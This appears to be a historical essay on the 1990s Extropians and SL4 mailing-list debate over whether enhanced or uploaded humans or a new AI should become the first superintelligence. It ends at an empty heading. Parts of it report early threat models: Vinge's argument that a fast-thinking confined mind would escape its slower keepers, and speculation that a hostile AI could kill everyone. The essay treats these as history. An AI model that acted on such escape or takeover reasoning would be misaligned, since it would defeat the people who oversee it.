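# Enhance Humans or Build New Minds: How an Early Debate Shaped AI Safety Priorities

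## The mailing lists and the three routes to greater intelligence

In the late 1990s and early 2000s, a few hundred people argued, mainly on the mailing lists Extropians and SL4, about how the first minds smarter than humans should come about. Some wanted those minds to begin as people, with improved brains or with brains copied into computers. Others wanted to program a new kind of mind, or expected that somebody soon would. The argument mattered beyond the lists because some participants later helped build the field of AI safety. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught programmer and writer who was nineteen in the spring of 1999, co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000. Nick Bostrom, then a young Swedish philosopher, later wrote *Superintelligence* (2014), which brought many of the lists' worries to a general audience.

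Members of both camps used "the Singularity" to mean the creation of greater-than-human intelligence and whatever follows from it. They called a mind far beyond human ability a superintelligence or, borrowing from the novels of Vernor Vinge, a Power. In March 1999, Yudkowsky summarized the disagreement in *Re: Yudkowsky's AI (again)* as "whether the seed Power should be a human or an AI". This report calls the two positions human-first and AI-first, which are modern labels. Some members held both positions at different times, so the date of a post matters as much as its author.

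### Extropians and SL4

Extropianism, whose name inverts "entropy", was a mostly Californian strand of transhumanism, the view that people can and should use technology to escape biological limits such as ageing and fixed intelligence. The philosopher Max More and his collaborator T. O. Morrow published the first issue of the magazine *Extropy* in 1988, and the email list followed in 1991. A reporter from The Observer (1995) described a group of members crammed into a Culver City apartment as programmers, philosophy graduates, researchers, scientists and libertarians.

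Libertarians were on the list from the start. Fred Moulton, an early subscriber, heard of it through a message to a libertarian mailing list. In *Call To Libertarians*, Moulton (2011) recalled that virtually everyone in the first couple of years either was a libertarian or understood the philosophy well enough to avoid the usual mistakes about it. He could think of at least one socialist. He also named the books that had shaped early members, starting with Eric Drexler's *Engines of Creation* (1986), which introduced most of them to nanotechnology. More (1997), in *Re: History of Transhumanism and Extropy*, insisted that the Extropian Principles, the movement's statement of shared values, had never included libertarianism as a defining idea. But his claim was about the principles rather than the members' own politics. The sociologist James Hughes, looking at the membership in *The Politics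 of Transhumanism* (2002), found mostly young, well-educated American men who shared the magazine's radical libertarianism.

It is less clear how much else they shared. The economist Robin Hanson, who was on the list, wrote in *The Extropian Principles* (Hanson, 1996) that he had "long been curious" whether members really shared More's attitudes. He guessed that technical understanding and a willingness to think carefully about the future united them. He proposed a survey, with a control group of non-Extropians, to find out.

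Some subscribers became well known. Wikipedia's list of notable members, reproduced in *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list* (2026), includes Drexler, Hanson, Bostrom, Yudkowsky, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, Julian Assange, and the cryptographers Hal Finney, Wei Dai and Nick Szabo. But the group was small. A March 2000 thread about membership was titled "328 subscribers". Hughes's revised paper, IEET's *The Politics of Transhumanism 2.0*, puts the number in the thousands, but that includes everyone who subscribed at any point over a decade, as well as the regional and topical offshoots. Hughes added that most people who thought of themselves as Extropians had never met another one.

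Traffic varied widely. List statistics that James D. Wilson forwarded to another mailing list in June 1994 show 24 messages in about twelve days. The archive's index for August 2000, *Extropians By Subject*, lists 1,633, on subjects from anti-ageing drugs to the Darwin Awards. Such volume drove people away. cryofan (2001), in *Re: META: move from mailing lists to slashcode-based site?*, quoted another member's remark that people who could not cope with it "simply aren't on the list". By then regulars were also complaining about other members. Atkins (2001), in *Re: META: To my fellow Extropians*, thought few real Extropians remained among the "newbies, trolls, and gibbering incompetents".

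People who wanted a narrower conversation started their own lists. In May 1998, More (1998) split Extropians in two, announcing in *META: Extropians list to become two lists* an open list where anyone could debate the basics and a members-only list for discussing ideas "in depth", including intelligence increase. That September, a member created a list on superintelligence and how to achieve it, and another member recommended a companion list on practical ways to survive the Singularity in *Singularity mailing list*. In April 1999, Yudkowsky (1999) invited applications in *LIST: Singularitarians* to a more ambitious, restricted list for people who wanted to bring the Singularity about "as fast as possible". He hoped to attract millionaires and AI researchers but feared an influx of "enthusiastic idiots". The charter excluded philosophy, ethics and whether a given future was desirable in principle,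 and left those topics to Extropians.

SL4, which Yudkowsky started in February 2000, lasted longer. The name abbreviates "Shock Level 4", the top of a scale on which he ranked ideas about the future by how much they unsettle people. Yudkowsky (2000), in *Re: META: How many Transhumanist Moms and Dads?*, explained that a person's level depends on which technologies they can take in stride, not just which ones they have heard of. Subscribers to SL4 were supposed to take the Singularity in stride, and Yudkowsky moderated accordingly. Yudkowsky (2002), in *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST*, called it a "topic focus" list rather than a "free speech" list, with advanced topics favored over rehearsing the basics. According to Arctic Fox (2001), in *Re: [isml] Making HAL Your Pal*, its members were discussing two subjects in April 2001: an open-source "seed AI" (a program that starts below human level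 and repeatedly redesigns itself into something smarter) and how the Singularity Institute should handle the press.

SL4's chat room shared a server with the Extropy Institute's, and the SL4 website acknowledged "considerable overlap" between the people in the two rooms, so the two lists were not independent samples of opinion. Somebody who found an argument persuasive on one list had often already seen it on the other. SL4's different moderator and rules still changed what people argued about, since the founder of an AI project decided which topics counted as basic there.

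### Uploading, amplification and a mind from scratch

Three routes to greater intelligence recur in the debate.

Uploading, which later writers call whole brain emulation, means scanning a brain in enough detail to run it as a program. Technicians would preserve a brain, cut it into slices thinner than a cell, image every slice, reconstruct the wiring and run the reconstruction on a computer. If the copy were faithful, the program would have the donor's memories. Its operators could also speed it up, pause it or duplicate it. Hanson had worked out what cheap copies of workers would do to an economy. The technicians would need to know how the brain's parts behave and connect, but they wouldn't need a full theory of thought.

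Intelligence amplification, or IA, adds to what an existing person can do through drugs, surgery, genetics, implants or closely coupled computers. A modest case is a chess player who consults a program during the game and plays better than the player or the program could alone. An extreme case is someone with an implant who can get the results of a calculation as easily as they recall a telephone number.

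With de novo AI, programmers design a machine mind from scratch rather than copying a brain. Vinge imagined researchers succeeding by accident and protesting in bewilderment that "all our previous models were catatonic" and that they had only been adjusting some settings. Of the three routes, only this one could produce a mind that did not start from a human one. Its motives would be whatever its builders had put there, intentionally or by mistake.

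The routes overlapped. An uploaded person could edit their own code, and a programmer with enhanced intelligence might be the first to write a working AI. The two camps argued over which route should come first because both expected the first smarter-than-human mind to strongly influence everything afterwards.

### What Good and Vinge had written

The expectation that the first superhuman mind would be decisive came from the British statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human in all intellectual activities. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better machine than people can. That machine could then design a still better one, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good thought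 it more likely than not that someone would build the first ultraintelligent machine before 2000. He wrote that it would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

Good's condition assumed that the machine would tell people how to control it, so they would not need to know beforehand. But the machine would tell them only if it was already docile. Good did not say in that passage where the docility would come from, and the later argument about machine goals developed from that open question.

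Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, gave the lists their vocabulary and most of their framework. Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, first presented at a NASA-sponsored symposium, named four ways in which superhuman intelligence might arise: computers might "wake up"; large networks and their users might wake up together; interfaces might become so intimate that the user counts as superhuman; or biologists might improve the human brain directly. Uploading is not among the four. Citing steady progress in hardware, Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if the Singularity came before 2005 or after 2030. He acknowledged that it might never arrive if single neurons do far more computing than people generally believed, as a minority at a 1992 workshop on machine intelligence had suspected. In that case, the computers of the day fell short of a brain by as much as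 ten orders of magnitude.

Vinge thought Good had left out the disturbing part, that such a machine would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. Drexler had argued that people could confine superhuman devices and examine their output safely. Vinge replied by imagining a prisoner locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. A year of the prisoner's thought would take about half a minute of the masters' time, and the prisoner would eventually find a way out. Vinge was equally doubtful about building rules into the machine's mind. He thought rules strict enough to work would make it less able than unrestricted machines, which competition would favour.

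He then turned to IA, which he thought people were neglecting because nobody recognised it for what it was. He expected it to be much easier than AI because in humans "the hardest development problems have already been solved", and extending an existing mind should be simpler than understanding one and then building it. He proposed projects that an ordinary computer science department could start at once, such as chess tournaments open to teams of people and machines, software that let users guide a program as much as it guided them, and networks that made a group more capable than its members. He also proposed more ambitious work on direct links to the brain. He estimated that a link carrying even 100 bits per second would help stroke patients, and that a connection to the optic nerve might carry a million if surgeons could place the electrodes precisely enough. He suggested experiments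 that would give animal embryos a high-bandwidth connection while their brains were still forming.

Vinge meant to argue in the essay that IA was the safer route, and people often remember it that way, but he admitted that he could not make the case. He had hoped the discussion would yield "some clearly safer approaches to the Singularity", but he felt sure only that the proposals might give people more options. He wrote that amplifying individuals would create "a rather sinister elite". Because evolution had taught humans to treat competition as deadly, he thought a creature built from scratch might turn out "much more benign" than one descended from "fang and talon".

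Both camps could therefore quote Vinge. Human-first readers could cite his claim that intelligence amplification (IA) was easier, and a later passage describing the best outcome he could imagine, in which humans become their own successors and remember where they came from. AI-first readers could cite his doubt about what an amplified human would be like. Vinge gave no argument that decided between the two positions, and he offered his remark about benign machines as a possibility, supported only by the point about evolution.

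### The nanotechnology deadline

Members considered this urgent because of nanotechnology. Drexler's *Engines of Creation* had described molecule-sized machines that could build objects atom by atom, including copies of themselves. Members looked forward to cheap goods, repaired cells and computers powerful enough to hold a mind. They also expected weapons against which there might be no defence, and self-replicating machines that nobody could recall once they had escaped. Many thought nanotechnology could plausibly cause human extinction within about fifteen years.

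Outsiders met the same fear in March 2000, when Bill Joy, chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, published a long warning in *Wired*. A *Washington Post* report on it went round SL4 within weeks of the list's founding, and Greg A (2000), in *Re: [SL4] washington post article*, preserves the text. Joy compared recalling a self-copying device to eradicating all the mosquitoes. Nuclear weapons are hard to build, he pointed out, and these technologies would not be, so the danger would come from "rogue individuals" more than from rogue states. He thought something like extinction might follow within two generations, a longer horizon than many on the lists allowed themselves. (Greg A, who ran a software company, replied that his company's automation products could help. Not every post in the archive repays study.)

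Most members of the lists rejected Joy's remedy, which was to give up the dangerous research. In *Re: Bill Joy again* (2001), Yudkowsky called the threats "more or less real" and the remedies "unworkable". If nobody could stop nanotechnology, the remaining hope was to have something that could cope with it, and for most members that meant a mind smarter than any human. Yudkowsky's strategy document of about 2000, *The Plan to Singularity*, set 2010 as the target date, explained why 2005 would be better, and included a section on what to do "If nanotech comes first".

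The deadline changed how members compared the routes. A safe route that took forty years was no use to anyone who expected the weapons in fifteen, and a risky one might be worth taking if it was fast. Someone who doubted the deadline had much less reason to accept the risk. Molecular nanotechnology of Drexler's kind did not arrive by 2015 and has not arrived since, so the premise that most influenced everybody's plans was wrong about the timing. Members could not have known that, but it affects how far their conclusions apply to people who do not share the premise.

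### What survives in the archives

The publicly searchable Extropians archive holds about 130,000 messages by some 2,000 authors over roughly eight years, according to *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list*. Its posts begin in 1996, five years after the list started. The list was at first open only to paying members, who could not share posts with outsiders. When a member remarked in June 1999 that nobody had archived the early days, Yudkowsky (1999), in *Re: Nextropians*, compared the loss to the burning of the Library of Alexandria. More (1999), who had kept practically all of the early posts, replied "Eliezer, relax!" in *Re: Nextropians*. His copy stayed private, so posts from the years when members first absorbed Vinge's essay are not publicly available. There is also a gap of about eighteen months between the last messages in the old archive and the first in the archive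 of its successor list.

SL4 survives as thousands of separate web pages. In *SL4 in more legible format* (2021), the AI researcher Richard Ngo asked for a version that was easier to read. A volunteer joined the pages into a single 128-megabyte file, which crashed his browser. Members of the restricted lists, by contrast, had agreed to treat posts as semi-confidential.

The surviving records need checking because they contain errors and gaps. The index for August 2000 dates its earliest message to July 1996 and its latest to February 2036, presumably because some senders' computer clocks were wrong. The Singularitarians announcement of April 1999 survives in two damaged copies. One has lost its bulleted lists, leaving only the word "OR", repeated, in the instructions for joining. The other has Yudkowsky's bullets but is missing web addresses and the last words of many sentences. Both copies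 give the launch date as "Sunday, March 11th", but 11 March was a Thursday. The covering note gives the correct date, 11 April.

Even a complete archive would be poor evidence of how many people agreed with what. In March 2000, Replicant00 (2000), in *Re: META: 328 subscribers - four who post*, complained that a few people sent thirty or forty posts a day, usually on the same two or three threads, while others wrote every few days or never. The whole list carried about fifty messages a day that August. If the complaint was even roughly accurate, a handful of people could have written most of the archive, and the other three hundred might have been silent because they agreed, were bored or had too much email. Yudkowsky had seen this problem a year earlier. The Singularitarians charter asked members to hold a vote and confirm at least 80% support before claiming that "Singularitarians" as a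 group believed anything.

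## The case for enhancing or uploading people first

In July 1999 den Otter, a regular on Extropians, called Yudkowsky's plan to build a seed AI "reckless to the point of being suicidal". He wanted members to work on uploading instead and, once the technology was ready, to upload everyone in the project at the same time. Paul Hughes (1999) quoted the passage and agreed with it in *IA vs. AI was*, which gave the ensuing thread its name. The thread ran into August and contains the fullest case in the public archive for enhancing or uploading people first, although only three or four people made it.

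The preference for enhancing or uploading people first was older than the thread. In August 1998, Jay's *Super intelligences* quoted Bostrom's remark that transhumanists tend to want to become superintelligences themselves, either by gradually augmenting their brains or by uploading. Dan Clemmensen, whom Paul Hughes had quoted that May, expected the first superintelligence to start as one person working with a computer, and doubted that an AI built from scratch would ever exist. Clemmensen was making a forecast, but Den Otter needed a plan because he thought AI would probably come first unless people did something about it.

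### The synchronised upload

Den Otter (1999) made an early version of this case in March of that year. He wrote in *Re: Yudkowsky's AI (again)* that a rational person would do almost anything to delay the Singularity until he himself could transcend. Another participant, Mike Lorrey, objected that somebody had to go first, and suggested interviewing candidates with lie detectors and having them swear something like an oath of office. Den Otter thought this would catch only bad liars and the openly unstable. He expected the rich and powerful to refuse the test or bribe the examiners, and thought even a sincere altruist might become genocidal after an upgrade. He proposed a "Singularity group" whose members would pool their money and brainpower and then transcend together, so that nobody would have a lead and they would not have to trust each other.

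Den Otter explained on 24 July that he used "uploading" to cover the whole range of neural interfaces and enhancements that could make brains more efficient and "less organic", not just brain scanning. He preferred gradual replacement because a scan would produce only a copy, which he considered useless to the original person. He accepted that all this was probably harder than writing a conscious AI, and thought people should therefore put extra effort into it and strongly discourage attempts to build conscious machines.

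Den Otter thought preparations could begin at once. He wanted as many people as possible to join a project, raise money, and enhance their own intelligence with any reasonably safe and effective existing method. He also wanted them to design nanotechnology in simulation before anybody could build it. Yudkowsky (1999) quoted den Otter's wish list in *IA projects (was IA vs. AI)*. It included escape craft, space habitats, food replicators, weapons and uploading.

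Testing would start with animals of increasing complexity. In his longest defence of the plan, on 1 August, den Otter reasoned that a procedure that worked on an ape would most likely work on a human. Human volunteers would come next. He preferred people who did not grasp the full potential of uploading, presumably because anyone who did might try to get ahead of the group. He expected serious gamers to line up to enter the "ultimate game". He thought the volunteers would face little risk if technicians left the brain intact and switched consciousness between it and the machine.

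After successful tests, everyone in the project would upload simultaneously. Den Otter did not mind whether that meant 600 people or 6,000, provided that a good security system stopped anybody from "ascending on the sly". The uploads would then have to make themselves more intelligent, a separate problem from uploading. Each would run slow copies of himself, try different settings on them, adopt whatever worked, delete the copies or merge with them, and start again. Programs without consciousness might keep everyone progressing at the same rate for a while. After that, he admitted, it would be "every upload for himself". Den Otter would use AI only when everything else had failed.

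Yudkowsky criticized nearly every stage of den Otter's plan. He doubted that den Otter could find human subjects without grabbing "random derelicts off the street", and pointed out that testing the scan would not show whether the later upgrades were safe. He also asked whether the test copies would mind when den Otter killed them.

His most damaging objection was about the equipment. He cited an estimate that a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project might eventually upload one person, probably destroying the brain in the process. To upload hundreds of people at once, and reversibly, den Otter needed machines as routine as supermarket kiosks. Anyone who could have uploaded earlier would have to wait for them, and the group would have to stop outsiders from uploading in the meantime. Den Otter had added to the difficulty in March by predicting that the technology would never become mainstream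 and that the Singularity would quickly follow a few expensive prototypes, which could not give 6,000 people an equal start. The plan also gave the project power over some people from the beginning, because den Otter wanted volunteers who did not understand what they were volunteering for.

Den Otter later loosened his plan for a simultaneous start. In December 1999, he suggested that there might never be a single uploading procedure, and that people might add hardware to their bodies and brains until the biological parts became redundant. He also welcomed Yudkowsky's offer to write a specialised AI that would upload everyone and keep them in step. He called this an elegant compromise, but noted that Yudkowsky could hide almost anything in the source code, so "once again it would all come down to trust". By March 2000, den Otter agreed, "for the time being", that the uploads might need a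 program to keep the peace among them, and his main question was how intelligent it should be. Everyone would have to trust that program, although the simultaneous start was supposed to make trust unnecessary.

### Mercy and room for error

Den Otter objected to the AI-first plan mainly because it would make people dependent. If he was not among the first to upload, he wrote, he could only "meekly wait" and hope that whoever or whatever became superintelligent first would have mercy on him. He thought that attitude suited a devout Christian better than a transhumanist. In his original post, part of which survives in a reply from Billy Brown, he was surprised that "fiercely individualistic/libertarian people" were so eager to throw themselves at the mercy of a machine. He objected to depending on other humans too, and wrote in November 1999 that he did not want "anyone or anything else" to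 have a head start.

Den Otter also argued that a mistake with AI would be worse than a mistake with nanotechnology. Yudkowsky wanted AI quickly because he expected nanotechnology to destroy the world first. Den Otter replied that people could run from nanotechnology, hide from it or fight it, and that any nanotechnology advanced enough to destroy the world could also carry some of them into space. They could do none of this against a superhuman AI, he said, because intelligence was "the ultimate weapon". He argued that even a full-scale nuclear war would leave most people alive, and that defenders might hold off runaway replicators with replicators of their own, but that a malevolent AI would kill everyone. He would therefore accept more years of exposure to nanotechnology if they reduced the chance of a hostile AI.

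Yudkowsky saw little difference between vaporising the Earth and "just toasting it to charcoal", and he thought an AI could at least have a conscience. He thought humanity had survived nuclear weapons because few countries had them and each could see the others' arsenals growing, whereas with mature nanotechnology one person in a laboratory could go from nothing to a complete arsenal in hours. If he was right, nanotechnology would not leave the room for error den Otter expected, since den Otter's comparison depends on a nanotechnology disaster leaving survivors. Neither could test this, and both were extrapolating from fifty years of nuclear weapons.

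Even if there were survivors, the argument is stronger for humanity than for den Otter himself. Humanity could recover from a disaster that killed nine people in ten, but he would probably die in it. Since he cared most about his own survival, he had to assume that he would be one of the survivors.

Den Otter did claim that mass uploading would help people outside the project. If the uploads kept the important parts of their personalities, the altruists among them would protect ordinary humans, and the rest would probably compromise rather than risk a lethal fight. If uploading changed people beyond recognition, humanity would be no worse off than after an AI takeover. Yudkowsky accepted that both outcomes were possible but considered the second much more likely, and he thought the slower route left more time for a war to kill everybody first. Den Otter's later remarks gave outsiders more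 reason to doubt him. In March 2000 he called erasing the rest of humanity "optional" for the uploads, and added that every ascending mind would do it if it was the most logical course.

### Different reasons for the same preference

Paul Hughes, who posted as paul@i2.to, cared less about being among the first. He wrote on 23 July that he had been promoting IA all along, seemed to be in a minority, and felt more alienated from the official extropian and transhumanist movements over this than over any other issue. He complained that most members worshipped Marvin Minsky and the roboticist Hans Moravec. He said Minsky's contemptuous behaviour at Extro 3, an Extropian conference, had strengthened his belief that many AI researchers did not have "our best interest in mind". Minsky's behaviour was weak evidence about other researchers, but Yudkowsky gave Hughes stronger evidence within the hour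 when he asked to be included in the list because his first allegiance was not to humanity.

On 26 July, Paul Hughes asked why nanotechnology should not be open-source if AI was going to be. He thought secretive governments and corporations would otherwise develop it alone. He agreed that den Otter had almost no chance of being among the first half-dozen uploads, but still asked why anybody expected a superhuman AI to be benevolent. In a related thread that August, he argued that governments and corporations exist to perpetuate themselves and care about their members no more than he cared about a few of his blood cells. He said a corporation could lay off 20,000 workers and not mind as long as its share price kept rising.

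He may have been less isolated than he felt. In a post that Robert Bradbury quoted on 4 August, he counted den Otter and Max More, president of the Extropy Institute, on his side. More had written a week earlier that he favoured augmenting people over building independent superintelligences. He did not want to be superseded by something better, but "to *become* something better". He also thought it sensible to face any hostile superintelligence from a position of strength. But he rejected den Otter's assumption that a superintelligence would see other minds as rivals. By that logic, he wrote, adults should keep children ignorant to avoid competition from them. Den Otter was unmoved, and replied that people should experiment with strong AI only after becoming posthuman themselves.

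People labeled human-first wanted different things. Den Otter wanted to survive in person, without a break in consciousness. Like More, he also wanted to take part in whatever came next. After seeing a television interview in which Moravec seemed content for machines to replace people and remember them as parents, den Otter wrote that he "couldn't care less about offspring". Hughes distrusted concentrated power. Loyalty to humanity as a whole is harder to find in the thread, though Hughes appealed to it when he complained about AI researchers, and den Otter's warning that a hostile AI would kill everyone depends on it.

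These motives can lead to different policies. A person who distrusts concentrated power has good reason to fear 6,000 self-selected uploads, and might prefer to publish the technology. Someone loyal to humanity could accept an AI that reliably protected everyone, and that AI would satisfy More's wish if it also improved anyone who asked. Den Otter would still have objected to depending on it, because he thought nobody could trust a rapidly evolving mind to keep its original instructions.

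### Hanson's upload economy

Den Otter expected the Singularity to follow the first wave of uploads almost immediately. Hanson had already described a slower transition, in which uploads took jobs, borrowed money and competed with everyone else. He asked what would happen if uploads arrived before AI, but did not present them as the safer choice.

*If Uploads Come First* (Hanson, 1994) starts from the possibility that AI is one of the hardest design problems people will ever face. Computers as powerful as brains might then exist well before anybody could program them to think. Meanwhile, scientists might learn enough about cells and synapses for engineers to upload a mind without understanding how it works, as programmers sometimes do when they port software. Engineers could not substantially redesign a mind they did not understand, so uploads would think like ordinary people, although some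 would think much faster. Hanson calculated that an upload with a body 7 millimetres tall might live about 260 times faster than usual on 16 watts of power.

The largest effects come from copying. Hanson imagined an uploaded contract lawyer who has no strong feelings about whether more people like her exist. Somebody offers to lend a copy of her the price of its computer and body. She agrees if the copy could repay the loan and still have a life worth living. Each new copy adds to the supply of contract lawyers and lowers their wage, so she keeps agreeing until the wage only just covers the loan repayments plus the lowest income she would accept for a copy. The upload who would accept the lowest income for her copies therefore sets the wage for the whole profession, and a large fraction of all contract lawyers are copies of her.

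A few willing uploads would be enough to push wages down, as long as there were too many to collude to keep them high. Even a profession with no uploads would not be protected for long, because copies could borrow money to train for it. Hanson thought janitors would keep their jobs longer than programmers, since early uploads would lack good bodies.

Total wealth would still rise, because the many additional workers would produce more. Whether a particular person gained would depend on what they owned. If someone earned half their income from wages and half from investments, and their wages fell by four fifths while their investment income tripled, their total income would rise by 60 per cent. Someone who lived on wages alone would lose four fifths of their income. Hanson advised readers to diversify their assets early, and suggested that governments tax uploads and compensate the losers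 if voters demanded action. He acknowledged that political systems often fail to reach such deals, even when everybody could benefit.

Hanson also expected natural selection to start acting on human values again. It works slowly in ordinary populations because children take decades to grow up and do not reliably share their parents' values. A copy of an upload is immediately an adult with all of the original's values. Uploads who valued life even when it was hard, and who would work for very little, would soon outnumber those who wanted comfort. Over many rounds of copying, selection would favour whoever earned the most money for making further copies and would eliminate "frills" that did not add to productivity. It would also favour people who did not much mind when a copy ran out of money and lost its body, and who saw this as like forgetting a party after drinking too much. Investors could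 speed up the process by lending to the people with the most extreme and pliable values. Hanson warned that somebody might use torture to change values faster, and that pirates might steal one copy of a person and make millions of slaves from it.

Hanson did not consider this a disaster. He reasoned that poor copies would have chosen many poorer lives over one richer life, much as parents choose the expense of children. He also opposed delaying uploading, because computers would keep getting cheaper while politicians held it back. The first few dozen uploads might then fill nearly every job with billions of fast copies before anyone else could compete. He thought the best protection against a violent takeover was to let uploads live, work and trade among ordinary people, and that banishing them to space or treating them as property would make a revolt more likely.

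These arguments create a problem for den Otter that Yudkowsky did not raise in their exchange. If 6,000 people uploaded at the same moment with identical resources and were free to copy themselves, some would do so faster than others, and the descendants of those most willing to copy would soon be the majority. An equal start would delay that outcome only if somebody also controlled copying afterwards. Den Otter might have answered that his uploads would become superintelligent too quickly for Hanson's economics to apply, since Hanson expected the upload era to end once people could substantially modify minds. But his plan would then depend even more on upgrading everyone at the same rate.

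### Enhancement without uploading

The thread's title set IA against AI, and den Otter wrote as though Yudkowsky opposed both enhancing and uploading people. Yudkowsky corrected him twice on 1 August. He first wrote that he had "never, ever said that IA is a waste of time" and had said so only of uploading, which he thought would arrive too late to matter. A few hours later he wrote that he was "real big on IA" but was not an uploader. Den Otter also counted every neural implant as a step in uploading, while Yudkowsky used the word for copying a brain into a computer. By 5 August Yudkowsky was using "IA" to mean neurosurgery on living people.

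Yudkowsky had been writing about such surgery since he was seventeen. His essay *Algernon's Law* (Yudkowsky, 1996, updated February 1999) is named after the mouse in Daniel Keyes's story *Flowers for Algernon*. The law is that any simple major enhancement to human intelligence is "a net evolutionary disadvantage". If a simple mutation made people much cleverer without any drawback, it would probably have spread already, so any simple improvement that remains must have a drawback. Natural selection removes traits that reduce the number of surviving children, but a person might gladly accept several blind spots in exchange for one exceptional ability. Surgeons could also combine changes that would each be harmful alone, which would take eons to happen through evolution.

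Yudkowsky's proposed method relied on a guess that particular emotions evolved to activate particular mental abilities. He tentatively linked frustration with designing things and despair with working out causes. Experimenters would use brain scans and recordings of people solving problems to identify the emotion that went with an ability. They would then implant a device to stimulate that emotion continuously, preferably in childhood, so that the brain devoted more neurons to that ability and fewer to others. They would test the implants in chimpanzees for a year before moving on to children, and Yudkowsky wanted informed consent from the children themselves, not their parents.

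His main human example was himself. He believed he was born with a natural version of the condition, and cited as evidence a very high score on a university entrance test at age eleven and a collapse of mental energy a year or two later. He admitted that he had noticed much of the supporting detail only after forming the theory, and that skipping a school year had made his test ranking meaningless. The law is a sensible warning to anyone who expects improvements without drawbacks, but the surgical programme was based on one self-diagnosed case.

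Yudkowsky nevertheless told den Otter that IA was probably the easiest Singularity project in strictly technological terms. He thought a few million dollars might be enough for a group willing to improvise and "take casualties", though the work would be wildly illegal. He offered his knowledge, his genes, time in a brain scanner and permission to grow a clone to anyone who would attempt it, including China and Saddam Hussein, because he thought developing the technology mattered more than who had it. Den Otter would never have said that about uploading, but Yudkowsky could say it about IA because he wanted enhanced humans as a means to AI and expected most of them to devote their lives to building it.

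## The case for building a new mind first

Yudkowsky put AI ahead of enhancement because he thought the world was running out of time. In January 1999, Bryan Moss invited fellow Extropians to sketch, for fun, how the next few major technologies might turn out. *Major Technologies* (Yudkowsky, 1999) replied with a forecast that mostly ended badly. "Neurohackers" would start altering brains, beginning with a treatment that removed evolved limits on mental energy. Religious riots would follow, most governments would ban the work, and the technical community might secede from the United States. Nanotechnology could arrive at any moment. Its developers would naively publish what they knew, and somebody would reduce the Earth to "grey goo", a mass of runaway replicators.

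He saw that nanotechnology would also make computers powerful enough for a superhuman AI. But existing AI programs would be too crude to use them, and programs designed for unlimited computing power would take months to debug, and somebody would destroy the world in that time. Enhanced humans would probably come too late as well, because the most useful changes had to start in infancy and the children would then need time to grow up. "Humanity's primary hope of survival lies in a quick kill via AI", he wrote, meaning a fast success before nanotechnology matured. He thought the best route was an open-source project on the scale of Linux, the free operating system written largely by volunteers, and he intended to oversee it "at some point". In the meantime, he wanted nanotechnology researchers to work in threes, take the best available truth tests and, ideally, keep their equipment on the Moon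 next to a nuclear weapon.

A month earlier, Yudkowsky (1998) had told Paul Hughes why he ruled out a slower path. He argued that as technology improves, it takes fewer resources to create a superintelligence or to destroy the world, until one person with nanotechnology can do either. He also thought a trustworthy group could not keep the technology to itself, because a group small enough to contain no cheaters would be too small to develop it. Delay would therefore leave the world at risk for longer without removing any of the dangers.

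That argument works only if the AI is less dangerous than the years of waiting it saves. Yudkowsky did not claim to know that it was, and he ended the same message by saying that all anyone could do was "open up the box and find out if we live".

In his July 1999 exchange with den Otter, Yudkowsky added an argument about competition. Den Otter wanted everyone in his project to upload at once, and other people wanted to burden AIs with "coercions" or keep nanotechnology locked up until they could use it for space travel. Yudkowsky replied that every such condition slows a project down, so a "reckless researcher" who accepts none of them will finish first. This was a strong objection to the synchronised upload, but it applies equally to spending extra time on making an AI safe, which Yudkowsky was not yet proposing to do.

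### The Plan to Singularity

On 1 January 2000, Yudkowsky announced his full strategy to the Extropians list in *SITE: The Plan to Singularity* (2000). He had decided to write the plan before dawn one day the previous April, when he saw how a new programming language could lead to a self-improving mind. He believed the document, about 400 kilobytes of text, was the first attempt to sketch a complete path to the Singularity, and he intended to spend his life carrying it out.

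In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky defined success as the existence of at least one "transhuman", a mind beyond the human level, powerful enough to avert disaster and then take "the next step into the future". Failure was any event that sterilized the Earth and left no intelligent life in the Solar System. He thought most of his readers would want to share the Singularity with as many people as possible, so a war that killed billions "would probably count as at least a partial failure". His definition of success could be met even if no human survived. It also left the next step to the transhuman, since he expected the AI to improve itself until it could decide what to do.

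The transhuman was to be a seed AI. Yudkowsky thought earlier researchers had failed because they hoped that a few simple principles, plus a lot of hardware or knowledge, would produce a mind. They had worked in small groups on weak computers and adopted theories that implied those resources would be enough. He expected a real mind to need an enormous amount of original design, more than "any one project with a realistic level of funding" could manage, so he wanted to spread the work across the whole software industry.

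Volunteers would first build an open-source framework called Aicore. Programmers would then extend it with "domdules", or domain modules. Each module would let the AI represent a subject, notice simple facts about it, understand how those facts related to its goals, and invent designs. A company that wanted software to analyse its cash flow would write a cash-flow module and get general abilities such as planning and prediction from the framework. If the AI had already learned to look for anomalies in other subjects, it could soon look for them in the company's accounts.

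The most important module would deal with source code. People have a visual cortex but no "codic cortex", Yudkowsky wrote, so a human programmer is like a blind painter working pixel by pixel. An AI with a built-in sense for code could find bugs, simplify maintenance and reduce development costs. He preferred this to replacing human experts, which earlier AI companies had promised investors and failed to deliver. He noted that information technology accounted for half of all capital spending in the United States, so even a modest saving would give businesses a reason to adopt Aicore and pay for improvements. Their demand would also keep chip makers building the faster machines the final AI would need. As the AI got better at understanding programs, it would also come closer to understanding its own code.

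Yudkowsky modelled this approach on Eurisko, a program by the AI researcher Douglas Lenat that had produced original results in games and circuit design. He considered it the only previous attempt at an entire artificial mind, and found this "oddly comforting" because there was no long history of failure. He planned to match Eurisko with a first version of Aicore, then build a compiler that could optimise itself, and eventually the seed AI.

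Almost none of this existed. The new programming language, Flare, had half a megabyte of design notes but no finished design, and Yudkowsky apologised for "aggravated vaporware". The first version of Aicore was "simply an idea" that he thought would take at least a month to turn into a design. He still thought his existing ideas might be enough without another genius. He quoted the AI pioneer John McCarthy's estimate that the field needed 1.7 Einsteins, 2 Maxwells, 5 Faradays and 0.3 Manhattan Projects. He could not say how much of that list remained, but he hoped another 0.3 Manhattan Projects and one Drexler would be enough, and he aspired to fill the Drexler role himself.

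### The institute and the public

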